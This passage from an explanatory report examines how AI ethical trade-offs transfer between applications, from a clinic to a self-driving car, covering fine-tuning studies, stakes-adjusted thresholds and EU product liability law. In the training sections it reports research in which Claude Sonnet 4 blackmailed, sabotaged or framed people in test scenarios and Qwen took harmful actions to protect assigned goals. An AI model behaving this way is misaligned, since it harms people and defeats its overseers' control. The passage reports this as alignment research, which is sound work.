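Results from fine-tuning are more encouraging. Dierking and colleagues used everyday dilemmas in which each option represents one end of a cultural value, such as individual choice or loyalty to the group. They trained models towards one end, leaving out every dilemma about work or family, and then tested them on those two topics. The training worked about as well on those topics as on the ones the models had seen. On held-out questions overall, models fine-tuned on labelled answers soon chose the trained side nearly every time. Fine-tuning worked for both ends of all six values, including ends that a model had initially leaned against.

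Of the fine-tuning experiments, this one is the closest to applying priorities learned from medical cases to driving, because a priority learned on some topics determined the choice on others. But the training labels always favoured the same side, as Agarwal and Choudhury's did. The test also didn't separate the value from the wording that usually accompanies it, so a model could have done well by spotting words like "independent" or "together".

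Before the training, the models could take either side when told to, but as it went on, they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction. In most of these failures, they could also no longer tell which option matched the side they had been told to take. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained one model just to identify which answer expressed which side. It went from almost never following both instructions to doing so on more than 90% of questions, and largely kept its trained default.

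This matters when a model trained for one application is reused in another. Suppose a clinic trains a model to accept fully autonomous refusals, and a car company reuses it with an added instruction to put other road users' safety first. The instruction may have no effect, so the company should test it on a case such as a tired driver who refuses to stop in heavy traffic before relying on it.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a model, Qwen3-4B, to apply whole moral theories instead of single priorities. They trained one copy on 119 dilemmas for utilitarianism, which aims at the best outcome, another for duty-based ethics and a third for virtue ethics. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a program scores them. An answer gained 3 points for choosing the action the theory favoured and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could gain up to 2 more for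 using the theory's vocabulary in its reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled beforehand which action each theory favoured.

On 50 new dilemmas, the utilitarian copy's score for its theory rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the duty-based copy's rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue copy never improved on its starting score of 0.586. An and Du produced these scores by putting the three theories' raw scores through a softmax, so they are not accuracy rates. A softmax can make a modest lead look very large, as it did with VALUEPRISM's shares. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, a raw lead of about 0.4 over both rival theories would produce a score of 0.964.

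An and Du also reported the best score each copy reached on the test dilemmas during training. The duty-based copy peaked halfway through and then declined, so stopping at a different point would have given a worse result. The test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training dilemmas, although An and Du describe them as out-of-distribution. The experiment therefore supports generalisation to new cases of the same kind, but offers little evidence about a second application.

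### Training on reasons

The best evidence that training can carry over to a very different situation comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop the company's models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where a model acts on its own as an agent and can protect itself or pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time.

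They first trained the model on near copies of the test. About 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. The model behaved the same way in these examples as before, but now explained why that behaviour was right. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

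A different dataset worked as well at one twenty-eighth the size. In it, users describe their own ethical dilemmas, typically ones where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives considered advice. Training on this advice reduced misbehaviour in the agentic scenarios to about 1%, even though the model never acts or faces a dilemma itself in the training data.

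Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near copies of the test didn't improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on near copies can therefore make a problem harder to detect without fixing it. For a car company, good results on driving cases that closely resemble the training cases would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

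The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that revision, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. But the revision may have improved the advice in several ways at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried to isolate it with a much simpler behaviour. They trained a small model on maths problems whose final answers were in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed 10% of its answers. When every training response also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94%.

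They then replaced that sentence with one unrelated to boxes: "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model still boxed 62% of its answers to non-maths questions. With other irrelevant sentences, the rate was between 21% and 62%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation. Stating the policy worked best, but evidently not all of the benefit came from its content.

#### Explaining the values first

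A model can also be taught reasons before it sees examples. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced model spec midtraining, which trains a model to understand the document describing its intended behaviour before it sees any demonstrations. Anthropic reports that this shapes and improves how the model generalises from later training.

The clinic example shows why that could matter. Suppose the worker accepts every fully autonomous refusal in a set of cases. Those cases fit both the principle that people control what happens to their own bodies and the principle that people should get their way. Under either principle, a tired driver alone on the road should be free to refuse to stop. With traffic around, only the second principle still clearly favours the driver. A model that has already read an explanation of the first principle may learn that principle from the same cases, which would be much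 safer in a car.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result for a related method. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that face a temptation and behave well, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. The two copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but they mostly scored alike on more realistic conversations. On agentic tasks, neither differed significantly on average from a copy trained without such documents.

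### Later training can erode a value

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned to put one principle ahead of another. Liscio and colleagues' classifier got worse at old domains as it learned new ones, and further training can weaken a model's values in the same way.

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model already trained on 3,000 texts expressing compassion for animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 helpful answers to general requests and a second copy on 5,000 coding examples. They repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning on 1,500 examples. The table gives the scores on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals.

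| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Coding examples | 65.2% |
| Helpfulness examples | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% |

Helpfulness training did more damage than coding under both methods, though reinforcement learning on coding still halved the score. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpful answers and compassionate ones draw on the same parts of the model, while coding mostly uses others. They say their results directly support only one recommendation, to test for compassion towards animals when evaluating a model after later training. They treat other strategies, such as training on coding before helpfulness, as untested hypotheses.

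The copy trained on helpfulness examples may have become a worse model in general, which would be a simpler explanation for some of the damage. Its score on the benchmark's control questions fell from 56% before the training to 22% after. The two reinforcement learning runs also used different scoring models, which could account for part of the gap between them.

A second result, on broader moral reasoning, looks unreliable. The coding copy beat the helpfulness copy by 25.5 points in a run on 67 English questions, but by only 2.8 points on the English questions in the multilingual run.

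De la Fuente and Conmy took a model trained to accept impermanence, a value meant to make it less inclined to protect itself, and continued training it on ordinary requests unrelated to that value. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of its improvement on tests of agentic misbehaviour, compared with 39% for a version that had gone through model spec midtraining first. They ran each comparison only once, so the exact figures could easily change, but the difference is large.

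A possible remedy is to mix ordinary requests, paired with the model's own answers, into the value training from the start. In the same experiments, this preserved both the value and the model's general ability, whereas adding the requests afterwards restored the ability but weakened the value. A car company that fine-tunes a clinic's model on navigation or customer service should therefore repeat the ethical tests afterwards, even if nothing in the new data concerns ethics.

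### Why the findings conflict

Agarwal and Choudhury's 98% and the Deep Value Benchmark's 30% are compatible because the tests measured different things. In Agarwal and Choudhury's dilemmas, the intended principle and whatever wording went with it could favour the same option throughout. Ashkinaze and colleagues scored models only on cases where the two favoured different options. A fine-tuned model might do just as badly on their test, or it might do better because 3,200 varied dilemmas are less likely to share an incidental feature than 40 examples built to share one.

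That design also explains why 40 examples were no better than five, since adding examples can't resolve an ambiguity they all share. Models stayed below 50% even when told to follow the value, which is puzzling. They did well when told which values the options embodied, so the difficulty seems to be working out the value from the user's choices. It is not known why they favour the superficial feature so heavily.

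The results from Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to reconcile. The reasons in Anthropic's data may not account for the difference, since OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had turned down the alternative. The later training may matter more. Kutasov and colleagues gave some models documents about the constitution, then put them through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, and the improvement lasted. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. De la Fuente and Conmy's results fit this account, since the value they studied faded when nothing in the later training supported it.

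The choice of tests may account for some of the rest. Blackmail is one of the few behaviours that both companies measured, and on that test OpenAI's model behaved better than the untreated copy whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs or badly behaved ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made AI misbehaviour more prominent, so that the model learned good behaviour more readily in later training. If so, some of the gains from Anthropic's stories and constitution documents could have the same cause. Comparing them with documents on the same subject but with the opposite moral would help to test this.

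An and Du's failure with virtue ethics also lacks a good explanation. They suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, so training could add little. But the starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve, and Dierking and colleagues shifted models towards values the models already favoured as well as ones they didn't.

The irrelevant sentence in the boxing experiment raises the most troublesome unresolved question, because it affects how to test any claim about reasons. If a clinic adds explanations to its annotated cases and finds that its model then handles driving cases better, it should train a copy on the same cases with irrelevant sentences of similar length instead before crediting the explanations. If that copy improves nearly as much, the model may not have learned the reasons at all.

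## Adjusting for different stakes

A car company that borrows weights, rules or a trained model from a clinic has to adjust for the different stakes on the road. "Higher stakes" can mean that a harm is more severe, irreversible or more likely, or that it falls on other people. Each calls for a different adjustment, and a team that raises the harm weight to cover them all will probably count something twice.

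### Tags, weights or threshold

| What differs | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| How severe or lasting the harm is | The harm tag |
| How likely the harm is | The harm tag, multiplied by the probability |
| Who bears the harm | Separate tags and weights for the person choosing and for others |
| Whether anyone can reverse the decision | The threshold for acting |

Suppose a car could prevent a crash only by taking the wheel from a tired driver, gaining two steps of harm avoidance and losing four of autonomy. With the invented clinic's weights, 1.5 for harm avoidance and 2 for autonomy, the score is 3 − 8 = −5, so the car leaves the driver in control. If the crash would be twice as bad, doubling the harm-avoidance tag gives 6 − 8 = −2. Doubling the harm-avoidance weight instead gives the same score. But if the annotators double the tag and an engineer then doubles the weight, the crash is counted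 as four times as bad, the score is 12 − 8 = +4, and the car takes the wheel.

Probability causes the same problem. A crash that would score 4 if it were certain scores 2 at a probability of 50%. If asking the driver again reduces autonomy by one step, the total is 3 − 2 = +1 and the car asks. But annotators often allow for probability without saying so, as the Andersons did when they scored a merely probable death at −2. If the annotators have already lowered the crash's score to 2 and the software halves it again, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the car does not ask.

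Multiplying a harm by its probability is also an ethical choice. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes patents from Google and Waymo in which a car adds up risks, each calculated as the size of a harm times its probability. By that method, a one-in-two chance of one death (0.5 expected deaths) is better than a one-in-three chance of two deaths (0.67). Krügel and Uhl point out that even someone who wants the best overall outcome need not accept this method.

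As the driving cases showed, harm to the person choosing and harm to others may need separate weights. *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* applies John Stuart Mill's view to medicine: doctors should not limit patients' freedom for the patients' own good, but may be justified in limiting it to prevent harm to others. If harm to others gets a larger weight, annotators should still give a pedestrian's broken leg the same tag as a driver's, or they will count the difference twice.

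A permanent injury is worse than a temporary one, so the harm tag should record permanence. Decisions also differ in whether they can be reversed. A car that accepts a refusal can ask again ten minutes later, but a surgeon can't undo the amputation of a leg. The harm tag already covers the loss of the leg, so the threshold should reflect only the lost chance to correct a mistake.

### Risk and the capacity to decide

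Doctors already adjust for stakes when judging whether a patient has the capacity to make a decision. An English court held that "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on this idea. In 22, the writers wanted the standard itself to rise with the risk. In 12, they wanted a fixed standard but stronger evidence that the patient meets it, and in the other 7 they accepted neither.

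*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. One assessor judged that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech therapist clarified that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she did have capacity. Different people made the two assessments, so the lower risk may not explain the whole change.

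Raising the standard is risky when tagging cases because it can count the same harm twice. Suppose an annotator scores the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic as less than fully autonomous because he may die. The harm tag already covers his death, and taking one point off autonomy is enough to reverse the verdict, so the worker keeps pressing a patient whose reasoning hasn't changed. Critics in eight of the publications that Berens and Kim reviewed similarly object that a rising standard confuses whether a patient is competent with whether to respect the decision. Asking for stronger evidence is safer because a team can do that by adjusting the threshold, without changing the autonomy tag.

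### Anchor cases

A tag of 2 can mean different things in different applications, because each scale depends on the cases its annotators have seen. When Anderson and Anderson widened GenEth's harm scale from ±1 to ±2 for the hay-bale case, the earlier cases kept their old tags. These included the passenger on the way to hospital, whose need scored 1 when 1 was the highest score available. A team that widens a scale should recheck such cases. In an application whose worst case is a broken wrist, annotators might well score the wrist at 2, which means a probable death in the clinic.

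Anchor cases are shared situations that both teams tag before a transfer test so that they can convert one scale to the other. Suppose the clinic's annotators give a broken leg 1 and a death 2, while the car's give them 2 and 4. Halving the car's harm tags aligns the scales. If asking a driver again gains 4 in harm avoidance and loses 2 in autonomy, it scores 6 − 4 = +2 without the conversion and 3 − 4 = −1 with it, which reverses the verdict. If the car's annotators had given the broken leg 1 and the death 4, no single multiplier would work, and the team would need a conversion table with more anchors in between.

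Another way to build a common scale is to mix outcomes from both applications and ask which of two outcomes is worse. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, used such comparisons to place 18 harms, from short delays to 100 deaths, on one scale for the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scale's order agreed with the model's answers for 98% of the pairs. The distances between harms call for the same caution as the kidney scores, since a fitted gap between a death and a broken leg doesn't show how many times worse the death is.

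Anchors should be concrete. In *General and Case-Specific Approval of Coercion in Psychiatry in the Public Opinion*, Steiger, Moeller and colleagues (2023) asked 1,107 residents of Basel whether they would accept forced hospitalisation, medication or seclusion for a particular person with a mental illness. They asked another 1,100 about dangerous psychiatric patients in general. The odds of approval were about 21 times as high for dangerous patients in general as for a described patient who had behaved dangerously. An anchor such as "serious danger" could therefore get very different tags depending on what each annotator pictures.

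### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that acting is right. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of wrongly acting. If it holds back, the expected cost is p × the cost of wrongly holding back. Setting these equal and solving for p shows that acting is cheaper when

p > cost of wrongly acting ÷ (cost of wrongly acting + cost of wrongly holding back)

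The clinic's weights predict that 62% of clinicians would try again to persuade the patient. We assume for now that 0.62 is also the probability that trying again is right. If both mistakes carry a loss of 1, the threshold for trying again is 0.5. Trying again has an expected loss of 0.38 and holding back has an expected loss of 0.62, so the worker tries again.

Now suppose that automatically stopping a car on a busy road also scores 0.62, but wrongly stopping has a loss of 9 and wrongly carrying on has a loss of 1. The threshold for stopping is 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. Stopping has an expected loss of 0.38 × 9 = 3.42 and carrying on has an expected loss of 0.62, so the car carries on. The same score leads to action in the clinic but not in the car, although the weights are the same.

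In the log-odds model, a threshold of 0.9 means that the score must exceed 2.2 instead of 0. This cutoff is the same for every case with those stakes, whatever its tags. Changing the threshold therefore works for a feature of the whole application, such as how hard it is to correct a mistake, but not for severity, which varies from case to case.

It is hard to estimate how bad each kind of error is, so it makes sense to try several estimates. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tries seven cost ratios for software that decides whether to keep a donated kidney in the usual allocation sequence. The ratios run from 0.1 to 9, which moves the threshold from 0.91 down to 0.1. For a score of 0.62, the decision changes when wrongly acting is about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly holding back. The car's builders then only have to agree whether wrongly acting is more or less than 1.6 times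 as bad.

### When a score is a probability

The formula works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that acting is right in 62% of the cases that score 0.62. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that with a calibrated score, a team can keep the same model and move the threshold when the harm from each kind of error changes. If the scores are overconfident, a threshold based on those harms can't guarantee the intended error rates, according to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026).

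The share of votes for an option may be a poor estimate of the probability that it is right. Suppose each of 100 clinicians is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and both options are equally likely to be right beforehand. If they split 62–38, the odds that the majority is right are more than 16,000 to 1, because each of the 24 extra votes multiplies the odds by 1.5. But clinicians who trained together may share the same mistake, in which case the majority could easily be wrong. We can't tell which situation we are in from the 62% alone.

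To check calibration, the team needs a separate standard of what is right, such as the decision of an ethics committee that has discussed the case at length. If the committee favours acting in 45 of 50 cases that score about 0.62, the score for those cases should be 0.9. The car's builders would have to repeat the check with driving cases, since a score that is calibrated for clinical cases may not be calibrated for driving.

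Even the answer format can affect how often a language model chooses harm. Jaipersaud and Creager gave Qwen 94 scenarios in which it could protect an assigned goal only by doing harm. Its average probability of choosing harm was 0.375 when it picked between two labels. It chose harm in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to call a software tool. A threshold set on multiple-choice answers could therefore fail once the model can take actions.

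### How stakes alter moral trade-offs

None of the following researchers took weights from one application to another, so their results only bear on how to adjust a borrowed trade-off. It is well established that people's verdicts change with severity. In *Worth living or worth dying?*, members of the public judged whether doctors should keep treating six severely ill infants. Only 4.6% thought treatment had to continue for an infant with no awareness, compared with 75.4% for the infant with the least pain and the best prospect of relationships. Fixed weights would predict this difference too, because the cases are tagged differently, so it is harder to tell whether the weights themselves change.

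Jaipersaud and Creager tested this directly in Qwen. They measured the importance of 14 goals and the severity of 18 harms separately, then used both to predict the model's choice in all 252 combinations. Adding the two explained 56% of the variation in combinations they had held back. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the severity of the harm raised this only to 59%, so severity in this model mostly works like a tag with a fixed weight.

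Other models may trade harm against benefit less readily. *ManagerBench* (2025) reports that all the models it tested avoided harm more as the share of people affected rose. Raising the operational benefit from 10% to 50% made some of them choose harm more often but had little effect on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Those two were already very cautious, so their behaviour looks more like following a rule than computing a weighted sum.

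In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program a car either to hit a wall, endangering themselves as the driver, or to carry on towards five pedestrians. In one experiment, 94 people faced the same risk of serious injury as the pedestrians, from 10% to 90%, and became less willing to choose the wall as the shared risk rose. If their weights were fixed, the majority who chose the wall should have become more willing to do so, because if five pedestrians outweigh one driver at 10% risk, they should do so by nine times as much at 90%. The effect was small, but it suggests that people give their own injury extra weight once it becomes likely.

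In another experiment, de Melo and colleagues varied the two risks separately for 276 people. Each risk had a large effect, and they had a smaller interaction. The interaction doesn't prove that the weights changed, because a log-odds model with fixed weights also produces one near the ends of the probability scale. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. Another 111 people chose how high the risk to pedestrians had to be before their car should swerve into the wall. On average, this threshold rose with the risk to the driver but stayed below it.

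Krügel and Uhl found no sign of self-protection when the risk was very small. They had 1,807 people in Germany position a self-driving car between two other vehicles, knowing that a collision would kill everyone involved. Participants kept further from the vehicle with more passengers, even though the middle position minimised the total risk of a collision. When one car had five passengers and the other had one, the fitted distance from the car with five was about 61 on a scale where 50 is the middle. It was about 58 when participants imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves, but the difference was not significant.

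The best clinical evidence here on harm to third parties comes from the Basel survey in *Approval of Coercion in Psychiatry in Public Perception* (Steiger, Moeller and colleagues, 2022). In that survey, 16.2% of respondents approved of some form of coercion when the patient endangered nobody, 29.3% when the patient endangered himself or herself, and 28.9% when the patient endangered others. Mill would have expected a large gap between the last two. But every patient described had a mental illness, which may have made respondents doubt the patient's ability to choose, so the result is weak evidence about a clear-headed driver.

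The evidence on reversibility comes from a less closely related study, *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* (Evans, Gross and Shandler, 2025), in which 149 experts each rated eight randomly assembled medical interventions for soldiers. The experts judged irreversible procedures significantly less ethical. The scenarios varied health risk and surgery independently of reversibility, so reversibility seems to matter in its own right.

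In the study closest to the clinic's dilemma, *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) asked 524 people about a human or robot carer whose patient refuses medication. Participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal than to put the patient's health first. The carer stressed either the gains from taking the drug or the losses from refusing it, but the researchers didn't vary how ill the patient would become. Varying these stakes, and repeating the experiment with a tired driver, would show whether one set of weights can cover both situations.

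### Referring a case to a person

A system can also refer a case to a human instead of deciding it. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives when this is worthwhile, assuming that human review carries a fixed loss and is always right. Suppose the loss is 0.5 for a review, 9 for wrongly acting and 1 for wrongly holding back. At a score of 0.62, the expected loss is 3.42 for acting, 0.62 for holding back and 0.5 for review, so the system should refer the case. It should hold back at scores below 0.5, act above 0.94 and refer anything in between. If the loss for a review were 0.9 or more, referral would never have a lower expected loss than both alternatives.

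The threshold depends on the ratio between the costs of the two mistakes, so multiplying both costs by ten leaves it at 0.9. But the range for referral grows to between 0.05 and 0.99, so the system should ask a person more often.

Reviewers can be wrong, especially on cases that divide experts. If clinicians split 62–38 on a case, a reviewer picked at random from that group has a 38% chance of siding with the minority. Such a case probably needs a panel with time to discuss it, though who must review it is partly a legal question.

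Builders can't rely on a language model to decide when to refer a case. When Chandak and colleagues allowed models to decline VALUEPRISM's dilemmas, about 99% of responses still recommended an option. The models also wavered no more on the cases that divided physicians, with an average correlation of almost exactly zero. Builders therefore need human verdicts on similar cases. If they referred every case in which neither option had more than 70% support, they would refer nearly half of VALUEPRISM's dilemmas, though ordinary cases should divide physicians less often.

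If a car refers the tired driver's refusal to a person and does nothing in the meantime, it has accepted the refusal for as long as the review takes. Asking the driver once more while the case waits is a better default because it has little downside and leaves the other options open.

Evaluators should count undecided cases separately from refusals to cause harm. Jaipersaud and Creager found that when Qwen had to piece together a conflict from a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs, but in 84% it neither took the action nor refused.

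## Liability and human oversight

A learned trade-off can predict people's verdicts well and still be illegal to use, no matter how many verdicts it was trained on. Agrawal and colleagues' models predicted about three quarters of the public's choices about whom a driverless car should kill, partly by giving different types of people different weights. In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry concluded that cars must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when a crash is unavoidable. In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to ban self-driving cars from weighing lives by personal features, which rules out weights like these.

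### Limits that weights cannot express

A similar limit applies in the clinic. Meier and colleagues note that patients with full capacity have a legal right to refuse treatment. This right holds even when the patient will die without the treatment. In a 2002 English case, a paralysed woman known in court as Ms B asked her hospital to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive, and her doctors were unwilling. The High Court found that she had the capacity to decide and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully.

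Fitted weights can lead a system to recommend breaking such a rule. Suppose the religious patient has refused the antibiotic several times, and the only options left are to accept his refusal or to give him the drug against his will. If forcing him scores +2 on harm, +2 on benefit and −2 on autonomy, and accepting his refusal scores the opposite on each, then accepting differs from forcing by −4, −4 and +4. With the invented clinic's weights of 1.5 for harm, 1 for benefit and 2 for autonomy, the total is −6 − 4 + 8 = −2, so the system would recommend that the worker inject him. METHAD's recommendations leaned the same way at first.

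Raising the autonomy weight to 3 would reverse this verdict, but a severe enough harm could still outweigh the refusal. The higher weight would also change the advice in cases where both options are lawful. It is safer to remove the unlawful options first and then use the weights to choose among the rest.

MedEthEx's rules come closer to a legal limit, because no amount of harm can override a fully autonomous refusal. However, they require the worker to stop trying to persuade the patient, whereas the law forbids only treatment without consent. A doctor may usually ask again, so the law does not settle whether the doctor should, which is the question MedEthEx addresses.

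Legal limits apply only under certain conditions. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult is presumed to have capacity unless someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself prove a lack of it. But English mental health law lets doctors treat some detained patients for a mental disorder without their consent, even if they have capacity. A team that takes the clinic's trade-off to another country or application has to check the legal limits again. A tired driver, for example, has no legal right to keep driving comparable to a patient's right to refuse a drug, and in many countries driving while unfit is an offence.

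The German commission also thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but that those who create the risk of driving must not sacrifice people who had no part in it, such as the person in the next lane. This is another reason to tag harm to uninvolved people separately. Deleting age from the car's inputs isn't enough to satisfy the ban on personal features, because a model could infer age from a pushchair or a walking stick.

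### Who pays when a borrowed trade-off causes harm

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if no one was careless. It counts software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

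Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, and their progress is uneven. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 4 December, says Ireland had not yet published a draft law, though its government expected to meet the deadline. In October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage.

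The directive treats harm to the driver differently from harm to other people. Suppose the car accepts the tired driver's refusal, and the driver and a pedestrian each lose €100,000 in the crash that follows. A court finds the car defective because it should have prompted the driver again, and puts 40% of the blame on the driver. The court may then cut the driver's compensation to €60,000. The manufacturer still owes the pedestrian the full €100,000, because the driver's share of the blame doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes other people. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of that money from the driver.

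Product liability, on the other hand, hardly protects autonomy. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. If a hospital followed bad software and saved the religious patient by force, he might have no claim against the software's maker, because he suffered none of these. His claim would be against the hospital, and the damages might be small, since the court awarded Ms B £100.

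A manufacturer that set its weights to minimise compensation would therefore make harm count for too much. It would pay almost nothing for wrongly pressing a patient but could pay a great deal for wrongly accepting a refusal, so the threshold for pressing would fall to nearly zero. Clinicians have a similar incentive. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, reports the concern that they will follow a program's opaque advice because departing from it could get them sued. Who pays for a harm doesn't change how bad it is for the patient, so liability is better kept out of the weights and considered when choosing which applications to enter and how much insurance to buy.

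### What the borrower takes on

How a company reuses a trade-off affects who else may be liable. If it copies three published weights into its own software, it is probably the only party liable, because information isn't a product under the directive, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. If it installs the clinic's commercial software in its cars, an injured person may be able to claim from the supplier as well. The supplier can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the car's design, and a clinic would have a good argument for this if it sold the software for patients who endanger only themselves.

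If the company retrains the clinic's model without the clinic's consent, it may become the model's manufacturer. The European Union directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that wasn't foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the hazard's nature or increases the risk. Moving a model from clinical use to use on motorways seems to meet both conditions.

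The rules on evidence make an opaque model risky for its manufacturer. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the cases, the tags and the fitted weights. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes that element excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions, but it needs records to do so. A table showing an autonomy weight of 3 and no weight for other road users, however, would support the pedestrian's claim.

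A disclaimer that the car only gives advice wouldn't protect the manufacturer, because a manufacturer can't limit its liability to the injured person by contract. Unless national law has removed the defence, the manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This would be hard to argue about the omission of the pedestrian, since anyone who compared the two applications could have noticed it.

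National law still governs most claims that depend on somebody's fault. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made these claims easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of companies. The same difficulty arises when a clinic, a software firm and a carmaker have all shaped one set of weights. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that Parliament is divided over reviving the rules.

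Italy has introduced its own rules on AI liability. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 creates a rebuttable presumption of causation for people harmed by an AI system and lets them sue the liability insurer directly. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or safety. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product, but its consultation runs until January 2027 and the law hasn't changed.

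### A clinic, a car and a chatbot

The same trade-off between principles might be used in a clinical adviser, a car or a chatbot that answers the public's questions. The table compares the main legal differences between these uses, which also vary by country.

| | Clinical adviser | Car | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for harm | Clinician and hospital, and the maker if the software is defective | Driver, or the insurer and the company behind the system if the car drives itself | Usually the company that offers it |
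| Main standard | Competent care and valid consent | Careful and competent driving | Still unsettled in many places |
| Who can intervene | Clinician or ethics committee, within minutes or days | Driver, within seconds | Often only the user |
| Record | Patient's notes, plus system logs if EU law classes it as high-risk | Crash data, but an EU drowsiness warning must delete its data | No general logging duty under the EU's AI Act |

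The clinical adviser has the clearest chain of responsibility, because a professional stands between the advice and the patient. Under a 2016 amendment to the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some decision-support software isn't a medical device, and so is regulated more lightly, if health professionals can review the basis of its recommendations themselves and needn't rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A short rule set like MedEthEx's could meet these conditions more easily than a language model whose priorities nobody can inspect. The exemption wouldn't cover a version that advises patients directly.

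For the car, liability depends on whether a person or the system is driving. A driver who ignores a warning and carries on is still responsible for the driving. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, however, a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and a licensed company answers to the regulator instead. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act still depends on detailed regulations, and the government planned to have it fully working in the second half of 2027.

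In a car, there is also little time for a person to review the system's decision. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping, a car that signals its driver to take over normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop. A tired driver presents a further difficulty, because the person with the power to overrule the car is the one whose judgement is in doubt.

Courts and tribunals have started to decide who is liable for what chatbots say. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved travellers. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies over the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in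 January 2026, so the court never decided whether the product was defective.

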